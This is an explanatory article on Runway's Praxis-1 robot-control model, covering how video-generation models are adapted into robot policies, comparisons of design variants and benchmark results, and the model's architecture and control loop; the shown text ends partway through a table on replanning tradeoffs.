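# How Runway's Praxis-1 turns video pretraining into robot control

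## What is Praxis-1, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Praxis-1 is an AI model that controls robots. Runway, which mainly makes video-generation software, announced it on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 11 November. The model takes in images from the robot's cameras, the robot's current state (such as the positions of its joints and gripper) and an instruction in plain language. It outputs the robot's next movements. In the first demonstration in Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), the instruction is "Pick up the tennis ball and put it in the box", and a two-armed robot does it. As Park noted in *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, a baseball lies on the same table, so the robot needs the instruction to know which ball to take.

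The model plans a task in short steps rather than all at once. According to a Polish press report, Spider's Web's *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026), it works out the next 1.6 seconds of movement, the robot moves, the cameras capture the scene again, and the model makes a new plan. It has to compute each plan quickly, or the robot would keep stopping to wait.

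Roboticists call a model of this kind a policy. It takes in what a robot senses, plus an instruction, and outputs what the robot should do next. They call a particular robot body, with its own joints, gripper and cameras, an embodiment. Embodiments differ a great deal. The three companies that tested Praxis-1 before its release ran it on a legged humanoid (Noble Machines), a six-axis industrial arm (Standard Bots) and a two-armed warehouse robot (Ultra). The six joint angles that position the industrial arm correctly would not work on the humanoid.

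Runway's September announcement described Praxis-1 as a generalist policy that works across any robot body or environment. In November, the company made a weaker claim, that the model adapts to new robots "with light fine-tuning", meaning further training on a smaller, specific dataset. Runway should be held to the November claim. Praxis-1 is interesting in either case because Runway trained it first on large amounts of video, including ordinary footage of people handling things, and only then on robot control.

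### The shortage of robot data

The standard way to train a policy is by imitation. A person steers the robot by hand or by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the policy until it outputs roughly the same commands as the operator when given the same images.

This works well in situations that resemble the demonstrations but tends to fail in others. Spider's Web gives the example of a robot that may lift a cup reliably in training and then fail because someone has moved a plate. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes robot models, similarly writes in *Beyond VLAs* that a policy that succeeds in its training scene often fails when the shapes or positions of objects change, or even just the lighting.

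Recording more demonstrations, in more places and with more objects, is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. An hour of demonstrations takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's, and someone has to reset the objects between attempts. One of the larger public collections, DROID, holds more than 50,000 demonstrations, all from one type of arm. Video is much easier to get. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3, its family of models for robots and vehicles, on about 348 million videos but only 8 million action samples, which include driving and camera motion as well as robot arms. The two units are not really comparable, so these counts give only a rough idea of the difference.

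Runway's case for Praxis-1 starts with the claim that every robotics project aiming at large-scale deployment faces a shortage of real-world data. In fields full of rare and awkward situations, such as household robots or self-driving cars, Runway argues that there is no practical way to collect enough. (The driving example is debatable, because cars can record data on trips people would take anyway, while hardly anyone teleoperates a robot arm in a kitchen except to record data.) By contrast, Runway says the public uploads more video of ordinary life in a single day than a robot lab could record by teleoperation.

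Runway goes further, saying that video is becoming infinite because generated video is reaching the quality of real video. This claim deserves more caution, since a policy trained on generated video would also learn any mistakes in it. NVIDIA gave Google's Veo 3.1, a leading video generator, a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a clip of the arm pushing the lever. The motion was smooth and plausible, but the arm's pinch gripper turned into a hand with four fingers. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* reasonably treats this as a one-off illustration.

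A larger problem, with both real and generated footage, is that ordinary video has no action labels. *ViPRA* (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025) says that videos of humans and robots are rich in physical interaction, but that the lack of action labels in most of them limits their use in robot learning. A clip of someone pouring coffee shows the wrist tilting and the cup filling, but it contains no joint angles or motor commands, and the hand is not a gripper. A teleoperated demonstration records the robot's own joint angles and motor commands, so it includes the actions that a policy must output.

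Runway's solution is to train Praxis-1 in two stages. The model first learns from video how objects behave and how tasks unfold, then learns to control a particular robot from a much smaller amount of robot data. The video stage is meant to give the model a better starting point for learning robot skills, not to teach those skills directly.

### Vision-language-action models and world action models

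Other developers had already tried to reduce the amount of robot data they needed by starting from a pretrained model. Until recently, most of them started from a vision-language model, which learns from images and text and can answer questions about a photograph. A policy made by adapting such a model to output actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The pretrained model already connects the word "mug" with what a mug looks like, so developers don't have to teach it such words through teleoperation.

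Praxis-1 belongs to a newer family called world action models (WAMs). A WAM is also a policy, but it starts from a pretrained video model or world model. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often by generating video of it. Runway defines a world model as a system that forms an internal picture of an environment and uses it to simulate what will happen there.

Given the instruction "pick up the mug", a vision-language model can identify the mug and perhaps say that it is to the left of a plate, because it has learned to produce text about pictures. But as NVIDIA notes in *Beyond VLAs*, it has not learned what happens to the mug when the gripper closes. A VLA therefore has to learn that from expensive robot demonstrations. A video model is trained to predict what comes next in scenes where a hand closes on a mug's handle and the mug rises with it or slips out. A WAM starts with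 whatever the video model learned from those scenes, before any training on robot commands. NVIDIA makes the same point about how a towel folds and where a dropped object lands.

Seen from outside, the two kinds of policy can look identical: camera images and an instruction go in, actions come out. The difference lies in what the network has learned before robot training begins. (Praxis-1 also predicts video alongside its actions, though a policy can build on a video model without generating any video when it runs.)

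Whether this head start is worth much in practice is a separate question, and NVIDIA has answered it in two tones of voice. *Beyond VLAs* presents the benefits as settled: a WAM learns from more varied data, copes better with unfamiliar scenes, and needs fewer demonstrations for a new robot. That post also promotes NVIDIA's own WAM. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* is more careful, and more believable for it. It offers the main arguments as hypotheses:

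- Working out an action is easier once the desired result is known, so a model that predicts the result should be better at choosing the action.
- Video models learn to turn descriptions into visible changes, which may leave less of the link between words and physical effects to learn from demonstrations.
- A robot dataset is small enough for a policy to memorise its quirks, and broad video training may counteract this.

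NVIDIA says these claims are supported by intuition, simulations and a few early results on real robots, "but not by clean matched comparisons yet". A matched comparison would train a VLA and a WAM on the same robot data with the same computing budget, so that they differed only in their pretrained starting point. Without one, a WAM that beats a VLA may do so only because it is larger or was trained on better robot data. The post's author expects WAMs to become the second major approach to building robot models, and thinks a hybrid of VLAs and WAMs will probably win.

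Video pretraining also doesn't remove the need for robot data. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*, which is mostly positive, acknowledges that a model still needs fine-tuning when it is moved to a robot with a different shape. It also notes that models learn depth poorly from flat video, so a robot may reach too far or not far enough even when the predicted video looks right.

### From GWM-1 to the open release

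Runway came to robotics through its own world models. On 11 December 2025 it announced GWM-1, a family of models built on its video generator Gen-4.5. GWM-1 produces frames one after another in real time and responds to inputs along the way, such as a camera movement or a robot command, whereas an ordinary video generator turns a prompt into a finished clip. One of the three variants, GWM Robotics, was designed for robot manipulation. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) proposed using this variant to test policies in simulation and to create extra training data. It also proposed using it as the pretrained base of a policy, which is the idea behind Praxis-1.

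Runway first used its world model to test robot policies. It ran eight VLA policies inside the model, which generated video of what each policy's actions would lead to, and the resulting scores had a 0.95 correlation with results from real robots. Park reports that the test involved 1,450 simulated runs and more than 16,000 ratings. This is decent evidence that Runway's video models can predict the consequences of robot actions well enough to tell good policies from bad ones, though eight policies is a small sample. It is weaker evidence for Praxis-1, because predicting where a given movement leads is easier than choosing the movement.

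By May 2026, Runway was offering to fine-tune a robot policy based on GWM-1 for customers' hardware and tasks. Praxis-1 came later and was the first robot policy that Runway promised to give away.

Runway announced Praxis-1 in September but did not release it for another six weeks. The announcement consisted mostly of short videos, with a single chart of measurements and no success rates for any task. When Park went through it on 29 October, Runway had not yet published the model's weights, licence, size or technical paper. On 11 November, Runway supplied most of the missing information by publishing the model and a technical writeup, *Praxis-1: From Video Pretraining to Robot Control*.

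Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) sets out what the release contains:

- the weights, which are the roughly 27 billion numbers that training produced and that make up the model;
- inference code, which runs the model;
- fine-tuning code, both for retraining the whole network and for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

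All of this is under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the code is on GitHub. Praxis-1 also works with LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library. A company called Reactor hosts the model for people who don't want to run it themselves. Runway lists suitable hardware ranging from data-centre processors to Jetson Thor, a computer mounted on the robot.

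Because Praxis-1 has open weights, a robotics company can run the model in its own building, inspect it and adapt it without asking Runway. The company could not repeat the training with the weights alone, because it would also need the training video.

Runway gives two reasons for releasing the model this way. First, it believes that the United States needs to lead in "physical AI", meaning AI that acts through machines, to recover its lead in manufacturing, and that American models for physical uses are not yet open or interoperable enough. Second, the release gives robot makers a model that they can run, inspect and adapt on their own terms. It also fits Runway's earlier commitment to an NVIDIA-led group that develops open world models, which Runway joined as a founding member in June 2026, as it announced in *Introducing the Cosmos Coalition* (2026).

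Runway takes a different view of open weights on its *Model licensing* page, where it sells access to its models' weights and help from engineers to customise them. It writes there, "Open weights hand you a weaker model and a to-do list." The two positions are easier to reconcile if the free model is also an advertisement, and the release post does invite companies planning a deployment to contact Runway's robotics team.

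### The claim about general video

In its announcement of Praxis-1, Runway says that its policies improve as it adds more third-person video, which is footage that shows the action from an outside viewpoint. It concludes that the amount of general video a model can learn from becomes the limit on how capable a policy can be. Runway also claims in the announcement that web video works as well as teleoperated robot video for pretraining, and it repeated this claim in November.

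If this is right, getting ahead in robotics would depend more on video, computing power and skill at training video models, and less on having a large fleet of teleoperated robots. Runway already has the first three and would benefit if they mattered most, which is a good reason to examine the measurements closely.

Runway supports the idea by comparing it to language models, which learned the structure of the world from available text and now work well in settings unlike their training data. The comparison is incomplete because a language model outputs text, the kind of data it learned from, while a robot policy has to output motor commands, which web video doesn't contain. The connection between video and motor commands has to come from another source, which so far has been robot data.

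The claim can be read modestly or ambitiously. The modest reading is that general video is a useful starting point that lets a robot maker get by with fewer demonstrations. The ambitious reading, which is closer to Runway's wording, is that the amount of video is the main limit on policies, and that more of it will keep making them better. A test would support the ambitious reading only if it kept the robot data fixed, added more and more video, and found that the robot's errors kept shrinking. If the gains level off early, or if a few more hours of teleoperation produce the same improvement, then robot data is still the bottleneck.

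## How can a model that generates video be made to output robot actions?

A video generator outputs pictures rather than the motor commands a robot needs. But most current generators make a clip by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps, and the same procedure works for any list of numbers, including gripper positions. Developers can therefore take a pretrained video model, add inputs and outputs for actions, and continue training it on robot recordings.

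Developers have more trouble deciding how the actions should depend on the video. A policy can generate the whole video and then derive the actions from it, generate both at once, or stop before the video is viewable. The choice affects how quickly the robot can react and what kind of robot data developers have to collect.

### How a video diffusion model works

Raw video contains too many numbers to generate directly. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses each clip into compact numerical codes called latents, and can later turn them back into pictures. One version of Wan 2.2, an open-weights video generator that several robotics groups build on, has an autoencoder that shrinks a clip 16-fold in both height and width and 4-fold in time, according to NVIDIA. Each latent position therefore stands for 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*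 lists 48 numbers for each position, so the generator handles about one sixty-fourth as many numbers as the original clip contains.

The generator is usually a diffusion transformer, a transformer network that generates data by removing noise in steps. During training, a program mixes the latents of a real clip with random noise and adjusts the network until it can separate the clip from the noise. The network also receives a text description and, in many models, the clean latents of the opening frames, so it learns to continue a given scene as the text describes.

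Many recent models use a form of this training called flow matching. Let x₀ be the clean latents, e a sample of random noise of the same size, and t a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise to mix in:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·e

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, with velocity e − x₀. The network v receives the mixture and the value of t, and has to output that velocity. Training minimises the squared error

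loss = ‖v(xₜ, t) − (e − x₀)‖²

averaged over many clips, noise samples and values of t. (Some papers run t in the opposite direction, which flips the sign of the velocity and changes nothing important.)

To generate a new clip, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1. It then repeatedly runs the network to get a velocity and takes a small step back along it, until t reaches 0. Finally, the autoencoder turns the finished latents into frames.

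### The same arithmetic with a motor command

Nothing in these formulas requires pictures. Suppose that at some moment in a demonstration the operator moved the gripper sideways by 0.10, in whatever units the developers have scaled the commands to. The training program draws a noise value of −0.50 and sets t = 0.5. The mixture is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.50) = −0.20

and the target velocity is −0.50 − 0.10 = −0.60. The network receives the number −0.20, the value of t, the camera images and the instruction, and should output −0.60. Subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture then recovers the true command: −0.20 − 0.5 × (−0.60) = 0.10. If the network outputs −0.40 instead, the squared error is 0.04 and the recovered command is 0.00, so the gripper would stay where it is.

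The network learns to remove noise from a command, rather than to output 0.10 directly, because demonstrations differ. If half the operators steer around a bottle on the left (−0.30) and half on the right (+0.30), a network trained to output the command directly with the least squared error gives the average, 0, and the arm hits the bottle. When the network starts from noise, its best estimate at t = 1 is still the average, but after one step the partly cleaned number lies nearer to one of the two answers, and later steps push it further that way. Which side the arm takes depends on the starting noise.

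A policy normally denoises a whole action chunk (a short sequence of future commands) at once. *OPENWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 16 actions, each with a gripper position, a rotation and a command to open or close. Position and rotation take three numbers each and the open-or-close command takes one, so a chunk for one arm has 112 numbers.

The same arithmetic works for video and actions, but the model must still learn what the action numbers mean. The new action layers start out useless and have to learn from robot demonstrations what a change of 0.10 does to a particular arm. NVIDIA also warns that the pretrained network must adapt its internal representation to data quite unlike the visual data it was built for.

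### Why predicting the outcome could help

A policy could denoise actions alone, and many VLAs do. The case for predicting video as well rests on splitting the problem in two. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, write the split as a product of probabilities. In simplified notation:

p(video, actions | now, instruction) = p(video | now, instruction) × p(actions | video, now)

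"Now" covers the camera images so far and the robot's current state. The first factor is the chance of a particular future given the scene and the instruction, which is close to what a video generator already models. The second factor describes inverse dynamics, which means inferring the movement that caused a change from pictures of the scene before and after it. This factor doesn't depend on the instruction because the video already shows the task being done.

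Inverse dynamics, which means working out the movements that would produce what a video shows, is usually easier than deciding how to do the task. A robot opening a drawer can approach the handle from above or from the side, quickly or slowly. Once a video shows the gripper taking the handle from the left and the drawer sliding halfway out, few movements would match it.

Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, in *mimic-video*, measured how much of the difficulty lies in each half. They trained a small network to turn a video model's internal features into actions, then fed it features from the real future frames of a demonstration, which no robot would have in practice. It succeeded almost every time, even when the video model had no training on that robot's footage. With predicted futures it did considerably worse, and fine-tuning the video model on robot footage narrowed the gap. So in this test,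 the failures came mainly from predicting the wrong future. (Real future frames also reveal which movement the expert chose, so the result is a ceiling rather than a forecast.)

Video prediction also lets a model learn more from each recording. Ye and colleagues point out that it can learn from every pair of consecutive frames. Even a clip of an arm fumbling with a cup can teach it how cups tip over.

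Runway claims that Praxis-1 has an "enormous head start" over a policy trained on action data alone. That is a weak baseline, because VLAs also start from pretrained models.

### Generating a video plan, then inferring the actions

The most literal design generates video first and then extracts actions from it. Yilun Du and colleagues built an influential early version, UniPi, in 2023. As NVIDIA describes it, a video generator turned the current camera image and an instruction into a sequence of future images, and a separate small network extracted the actions from consecutive images. The group had to pretrain the generator from scratch. NVIDIA estimates that this took about 1.67 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which was more computing than most robotics labs could afford. The approach became practical for those labs once strong video models with open weights appeared.

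The robot maker 1X (2026) used a modern version on its home humanoid, NEO. It took a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained it further, first on 900 hours of first-person video of people and then on 70 hours of robot data so that it would draw NEO's body correctly. Separately, 1X trained an inverse dynamics model on 400 hours of NEO recordings. That model takes two video frames spaced eight apart and outputs the movement between them. When someone gives NEO an instruction, the generator produces five seconds of video, the inverse dynamics model converts it into movements, and the robot carries them out.

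A major advantage of this design is that the inverse dynamics model doesn't need to know the task. 1X could train it on random movements that accomplished nothing, which are much cheaper to record than careful demonstrations. Such data may even be better for the purpose. On the project page for the work by Yu and colleagues, Stanford University's *OpenWAM* (2026) describes a test in simulation where the researchers trained inverse dynamics models on one set of tasks, froze them, and attached them to video models adapted to four new tasks:

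- A model trained only on successful demonstrations averaged 44.5% success.
- A model that also trained on altered movements, including failures, averaged 94.0%. A complete policy trained on each new task reached 93.0%.
- A model with the same mixed data that also received the instruction and the earlier history averaged only 47.0%.

The Stanford researchers suggest that the last result occurs because a model given the instruction can learn to go straight from instruction to actions, without relying on the video. This shortcut fails when the task changes. The researchers still used demonstrations of the new tasks to adapt the video models, so the test does not show that demonstrations are unnecessary.

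People can also inspect a finished video before the robot moves. On a task of pulling a tissue from a box, 1X generated eight videos and had the robot carry out the best one, which raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. The selection could be automated, though 1X left that for later.

Generating a video before each movement is slow. NEO's video model took 11 seconds on several processors to generate five seconds of video, and the inverse dynamics model took another second. If the tissue box slides while NEO is reaching, the plan is out of date. The video model also gets no feedback from the inverse dynamics model, so it cannot correct a video that no feasible movement matches.

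*Large Video Planner* (Du, 2026) keeps the video plan but does not use a learned inverse dynamics model. The generator, trained on 1.4 million clips of people and robots, produces a video of a human hand doing the task. Existing 3D reconstruction software estimates the path of the hand and wrist, and a step called retargeting converts that path into joint commands for a gripper or a robotic hand. The system scooped coffee beans and tore off tape, though neither task was in its training data.

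The model's headline result is a task-completion score of 59.3%, against 39.3% for the next-best model, on 100 tasks that outside participants proposed in their own surroundings. But these scores rate only the generated videos. A robot still has to carry out the plan, and it may fail because the hand tracker can misjudge depth and a two-fingered gripper cannot copy everything a hand does.

### Reading actions from inside the video model

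Most of the time in a video-first system goes into producing a clean picture, and the robot may not need one. The mimic-video system from Pai and colleagues stops much earlier. It works in three steps:

1. The video model receives clean latents for the camera images so far and noise in place of the future frames.
2. The program runs the model partway through its layers and takes the hidden states, the intermediate numbers that the model would have used to continue denoising.
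3. A small decoder combines these hidden states with the robot's current state and denoises an action chunk from scratch.

The video model has 2 billion parameters and the decoder has 500 million. The researchers first fine-tuned the video model on robot video using LoRA, then froze it and trained only the decoder on actions. Freezing the video model prevented training on the scarce action data from damaging what it had learned from video.

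The developer can choose how far to denoise the video before the program reads the hidden states. In simulation, a clearer picture of the future led to worse actions on average. The best single setting for all tasks left the future as pure noise and ran the video model only once. Adjusting the noise level separately for each task raised average success from 46.9% to 56.3%, but required more computation.

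Pai and colleagues suggest that a fully generated video contains artefacts unlike anything in the decoder's training data. This can only be part of the explanation, because they saw a related effect with real video. The decoder's errors were smallest when the real future frames were partly noisy (t around 0.4) and rose sharply as the frames became clean. Perhaps the network computes little useful information about the motion when it has no noise left to remove.

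The mimic-video results are among the better evidence for starting from video. For comparison, Pai and colleagues built a VLA with the same kind of action decoder and trained it on equivalent data. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, mimic-video succeeded 93.9% of the time and the VLA 85.9%. Mimic-video matched the VLA's best result with a tenth of the action data, and reached 77% with a single demonstration per task. On a real two-armed robot with humanlike hands, it packed parcels successfully in 72.2% of attempts, compared with 22.2% for the VLA.

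This comes close to the matched comparison that NVIDIA found missing, except that each training step of mimic-video on LIBERO used about 70 times as much computation as a step of the VLA. Pai and colleagues consider this worthwhile because computation is easier to buy than demonstrations. They also gave the VLA none of the large-scale robot pretraining that commercial versions get, which makes the comparison cleaner but the VLA weaker.

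Planning three seconds of movement with one pass through the video model takes 0.47 seconds on an H200 data-centre processor and 1.3 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The main drawback is that a person or program has no finished video to check unless the system does extra denoising. The system also used a single fixed camera, because the underlying video model accepted only one view.

### Denoising video and actions together

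A joint model starts with noise for both the video and the actions and removes it from both together, rather than passing information from a video stage to an action stage. At each step, the half-formed video influences the half-formed actions and, in most versions, the actions also influence the video. If the emerging actions move the gripper left, the video should show it moving left.

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA, for example, built DreamZero from a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan that turns an image into a video. They added only small networks to feed in the robot's state and actions and to read actions out, and they combined the views from several cameras into one frame so that the main network could stay as it was. During training, they gave the video and the actions in each chunk the same noise level.

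A joint model needs a loss that covers both outputs. Using the flow-matching loss from above for each, it can be written as

total loss = ‖v_video − (e_video − z₀)‖² + λ·‖v_action − (e_action − a₀)‖²

where z₀ stands for the clean video latents, a₀ for the true actions, and each v is the network's estimate of the corresponding velocity. The weight λ sets how much an action error counts beside a video error. If λ is too small, the network may improve its pictures while neglecting the 112 or so numbers that move the arm. If it is too large, a small robot dataset can overwrite what the network learned from video. Yu and colleagues simply add the two terms, which amounts to λ = 1.

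With this loss, a joint model can also learn from clips that have no action labels. Such a clip has no a₀, so training uses only the video term. The video error still updates the layers that video and actions share. When the model later controls a robot, it can better predict how the task should unfold, and its actions follow from that prediction. This works only if the model has also learned how its own arm produces the motion, which requires labelled robot data.

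Ye and colleagues tested this with a two-armed AgiBot robot. They gave DreamZero either 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of a different robot, both without action data. Its performance on tasks missing from the AgiBot's own training data improved by more than 42% in relative terms. That is a large gain for so little footage, but the clips were demonstrations recorded for the experiment, which are much easier to learn from than random web video.

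Praxis-1 is a joint model. Runway describes it as a diffusion transformer that "predicts video and actions together". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) and the robot policies in NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family also combine video and action prediction. Joint models can differ widely in how the two outputs exchange information.

Developers disagree about how much of the network video and actions should share. DreamZero processes both with the same weights, which ties them closely but forces one network to handle dense pictures and sparse commands. The alternative, a mixture of transformers, gives video and actions separate weights and connects them through shared attention, the mechanism that lets one part of a transformer's input affect another. In the Stanford experiments, the joint model succeeded on 96.6% of the longest LIBERO tasks with separate weights and 93.6% with shared ones.

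*Action Images* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that adding action modules to a video model leaves much of its pretrained knowledge unused. It instead draws the actions as images from several viewpoints, so that the video model can generate them in the format it was trained on. According to NVIDIA, Cosmos Policy encodes actions as extra latent frames and recovers the commands by averaging over each frame. Both approaches alter the pretrained model less, though an image seems an awkward way to convey a precise joint angle.

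Speed is the more immediate problem. A joint model has to denoise video for every new chunk, which takes many passes through a large network. DreamZero could produce about seven action chunks per second only after Ye and colleagues made it 38 times faster through a long list of optimisations.

### Alternating video and actions in one sequence

A fourth design, used by LingBot-VA, treats a robot's work as one long sequence of chunks, each made up of a stretch of video and the actions that go with it. For each chunk, the model denoises the video in about 20 steps and then the actions in about 50, according to Hugging Face. While the robot carries out the actions, the program feeds real camera images into the model's memory, and the model uses them to generate the next chunk.

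This resembles the video-first systems, but one model produces both the video and the actions and keeps a record of what has happened, so earlier actions can influence the next video. If the gripper closed a moment ago and the camera shows it empty, the model has the information it needs to predict a second attempt. Each stretch of video is also shorter than NEO's five-second plans, so a bad prediction affects the robot for less time.

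The drawback is that the robot still has to wait for video before it gets actions. Training also differs from use. Yu and colleagues train their own video-first version with the recorded future, which is always correct, but at run time the action stage has to rely on a generated one.

These designs overlap. DreamZero denoises video and actions together within a chunk, but it generates the chunks in sequence and replaces predicted frames with real ones after each chunk, much as LingBot-VA does.

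### Does the order matter?

Published systems differ in their video models, robot data and tests, so their scores are weak evidence of which design is best. Yu and colleagues removed most of these differences by training four versions of one video model (Wan 2.2, further trained on robot and human-interaction video). The versions differed only in the order of generation and in whether future video and future actions could influence each other.

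| Version | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Video first, then actions | 98.6% |
| Video and actions separately, with no exchange between them | 98.0% |
| Video and actions together | 97.6% |
| Actions first, then video | 96.8% |

The differences are tiny, but every version scored close to 100%, so the benchmark could hardly have shown larger ones. On three two-armed tasks on real robots, including solving the last layer of a small Rubik's cube, the video-first version averaged 92.1% and the joint version 91.9%.

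In the version without any exchange, blocking the actions from the video prediction made no visible difference. That is hard to explain if a robot chooses better actions because it can consult a predicted future. NVIDIA reports a similar finding for Fast-WAM, which skips video generation when it runs and still roughly matches LingBot-VA in simulation, though NVIDIA's author doesn't think simulation results are enough to settle the question.

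The video model's earlier training mattered far more. Stanford University reports that on the longest LIBERO tasks, the joint version succeeded 27.2% of the time when it started from random weights, 62.2% from the original Wan 2.2, and 96.6% after further training on robot and human-interaction video. The last step also changed the model so that it could generate video in sequence, so the extra video may not account for all of the last gain. A reasonable reading is that learning to predict video gives the network useful internal features, and that a robot doing familiar tabletop tasks can use those features without a finished prediction. This may not hold for unfamiliar tasks, which LIBERO tests only lightly.

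### Plausible videos that fail on the robot

When a policy does rely on a predicted video, the video must be accurate enough to act on as well as look right. A video model is trained to match footage, and a gripper that closes one centimetre short of a mug differs from a successful grasp by only a few pixels. This adds little to the training loss, but a robot that copies the motion will fail to pick up the mug.

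1X saw this happen with NEO, partly because the video model captured depth poorly, a problem NVIDIA warned about. The generated videos also tended to show NEO finishing the task more often than it actually did. Choosing better-looking videos can filter out obvious failures, such as NEO lifting the whole tissue box, but not depth errors that aren't visible in the video.

Other videos show movements that the robot cannot make, such as a joint bending past its limit or an arm moving faster than its motors allow. In the toaster clip that NVIDIA generated with Veo 3.1, the arm turned almost immediately into a different robot with fewer joints, and at points it seemed to pull the lever up. No sequence of commands to the original arm could reproduce that video, but an inverse dynamics model given those frames would still output some movement.

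Video doesn't capture some of the information that matters for robot control, such as how hard a hand is gripping. Two videos of a hand holding a paper cup can look the same even if one grip is about to crush it. Ye and colleagues suggest that later models could predict touch or force as well as images.

The optimism probably comes from the training data. Expert demonstrations contain little about what happens when a movement goes wrong, such as when the gripper arrives two centimetres too far to the left. Researchers at Stanford University tested models that predict video from a given sequence of actions. From each starting scene, they ran 16 action sequences in a simulator and checked which of the 16 simulated outcomes the model's prediction most resembled. A model trained only on successful demonstrations matched the right outcome 21.1% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A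 model trained on altered movements, including failed ones, did so 71.3% of the time.

Frequent replanning limits the damage because the next plan starts from a new camera image, which shows the mug still on the table. But Praxis-1's plans last 1.6 seconds, which is long enough for the robot to knock over a glass.

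## How is Praxis-1 built, and how does it run a robot?

Runway describes Praxis-1 as a 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer. The mixture-of-experts design limits how many of those parameters are used at any moment, which reduces the computation needed for each plan. A robot that is about to knock over a glass needs a new plan quickly, and the model's speed depends on both the amount of computation and the computer that runs it.

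### Total and active parameters

An ordinary transformer uses essentially all of its weights to process each piece of the input. A mixture of experts contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for a given input. Adding experts therefore gives the model more room to store what it learns without adding much computation.

Suppose a model has 3 billion parameters that every input uses, plus eight experts of 3 billion each. The total is 3 + 8 × 3 = 27 billion. If each piece of input goes through two of the experts, it uses 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 billion parameters, called the active parameters. The model does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model, but it still needs memory for all 27 billion because the next piece may go to different experts.

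The numbers in this example are invented, except for Praxis-1's total parameter count, which comes from Runway's release post. The post doesn't give the number of active parameters, and the total alone is a poor guide to how fast the model runs.

"Mixture of experts" also does not specify how the model chooses an expert. In most language models of this type, a small network called a router chooses separately for each piece of input. A diffusion model can choose by noise level instead. The larger version of Wan 2.2 has two experts of about 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early steps, when the clip is mostly noise and the network sets the overall layout, and the other handles the later steps, when it fills in detail. Robotics developers also use "expert" for a set of weights reserved for actions, as in the mixture-of-transformers designs.

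Wan 2.2's two experts also total about 27 billion parameters, with about 14 billion active at each step. Praxis-1 may use the same arrangement, but a matching total is weak evidence for it. Runway also says it built the model on the video pretraining behind its own world models.

### What goes in and what comes out

On its robotics page, Runway lists the robot's state as one of the inputs. The state varies in length between robots. For a six-axis arm like the one from Standard Bots, it might be seven numbers, six for the joint angles and one for the gripper opening. A two-armed robot needs about twice as many.

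This is awkward for a model meant to work with many embodiments, because a network normally takes a list of fixed length. A common solution is to pad the list, filling the unused places with zeros. Hugging Face's *EVO1*, the documentation for a VLA in the LeRobot library, describes padding both the states and the actions to a fixed maximum size. With a maximum of 32, the six-axis arm would supply seven actual values and 25 zeros. Padding makes the lists the same length, but the third number might still describe an elbow on one robot and a wrist on another, and the model has to learn the difference from robot data.

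A joint model also has to align its predicted video and actions in time. The Stanford University models generate four latent video frames with each chunk of 16 actions, so each frame covers four actions and the video represents the movement more coarsely than the commands do. These models receive the robot's state only once per chunk. If the gripper slips partway through a chunk, the model can't respond until it plans the next one.

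### One control cycle

Praxis-1 plans 1.6 seconds at a time, according to Spider's Web. The number of actions in a plan depends on how often the robot takes a new command. At 15 commands a second, the rate NVIDIA gives for one of its own robot policies, a plan would contain 24 actions (1.6 × 15).

With that rate, a robot told to put a tennis ball in a box would go through the following cycle:

1. The control program collects the latest camera images and the positions of the joints and gripper.
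2. Praxis-1 receives these and the instruction. It denoises the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 24 actions over several passes through the network.
3. The program puts the finished actions in a queue and sends one to the robot every fifteenth of a second. Perhaps these 24 actions bring the gripper to just above the ball.
4. After some or all of the actions, the program collects new images. If the ball has rolled a few centimetres, the next plan starts from its new position.

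If each plan runs to its end, a six-second task takes four plans. The software for such a loop can be simple. OpenVINO's *Inference*, the documentation for a toolkit that runs trained policies, shows its core in three lines: if the queue is empty, the loop predicts a new chunk and adds it to the queue, and then it takes the next action.

The policy is only one layer of the robot's control software. A separate controller turns a command such as "move the elbow to 40 degrees" into electric current in a motor, and adjusts that current far more often than 15 times a second. A legged robot also needs fast software to keep its balance, since it could fall over well within 1.6 seconds. Carr (2026), in *TWIRL #23*, a guide to running models on robots, describes a hierarchy in which only the slow layers at the top can tolerate delay. Carr adds that the reflex-like layers below the main policy barely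 exist yet, so a baseball thrown at a general-purpose robot would hit and damage it.

### How much of each plan to carry out

A robot can make a new plan before it finishes the current one. In EVO1, for example, a developer sets how many actions the robot takes from each predicted chunk. The robot could predict 24 actions, carry out the first 12 and discard the rest.

Replanning more often lets the robot react sooner, but it takes more computing time. Suppose each plan takes 0.4 seconds to compute (an invented figure) and the robot stands still while it waits. In the worst case, someone moves the ball just after the cameras take their pictures. The program spends 0.4 seconds computing a plan that is already wrong, the robot carries it out, and the program spends another 0.4 seconds computing a plan from new pictures.

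| Actions used from each plan | Share of time spent moving | Longest delay before the robot reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (1.6 seconds) | 80% | 2.4 seconds |
| 12 (0.8 seconds) | 67% | 1.6 seconds |
| 6 (0.4 seconds) | 50% | 1.2 seconds |

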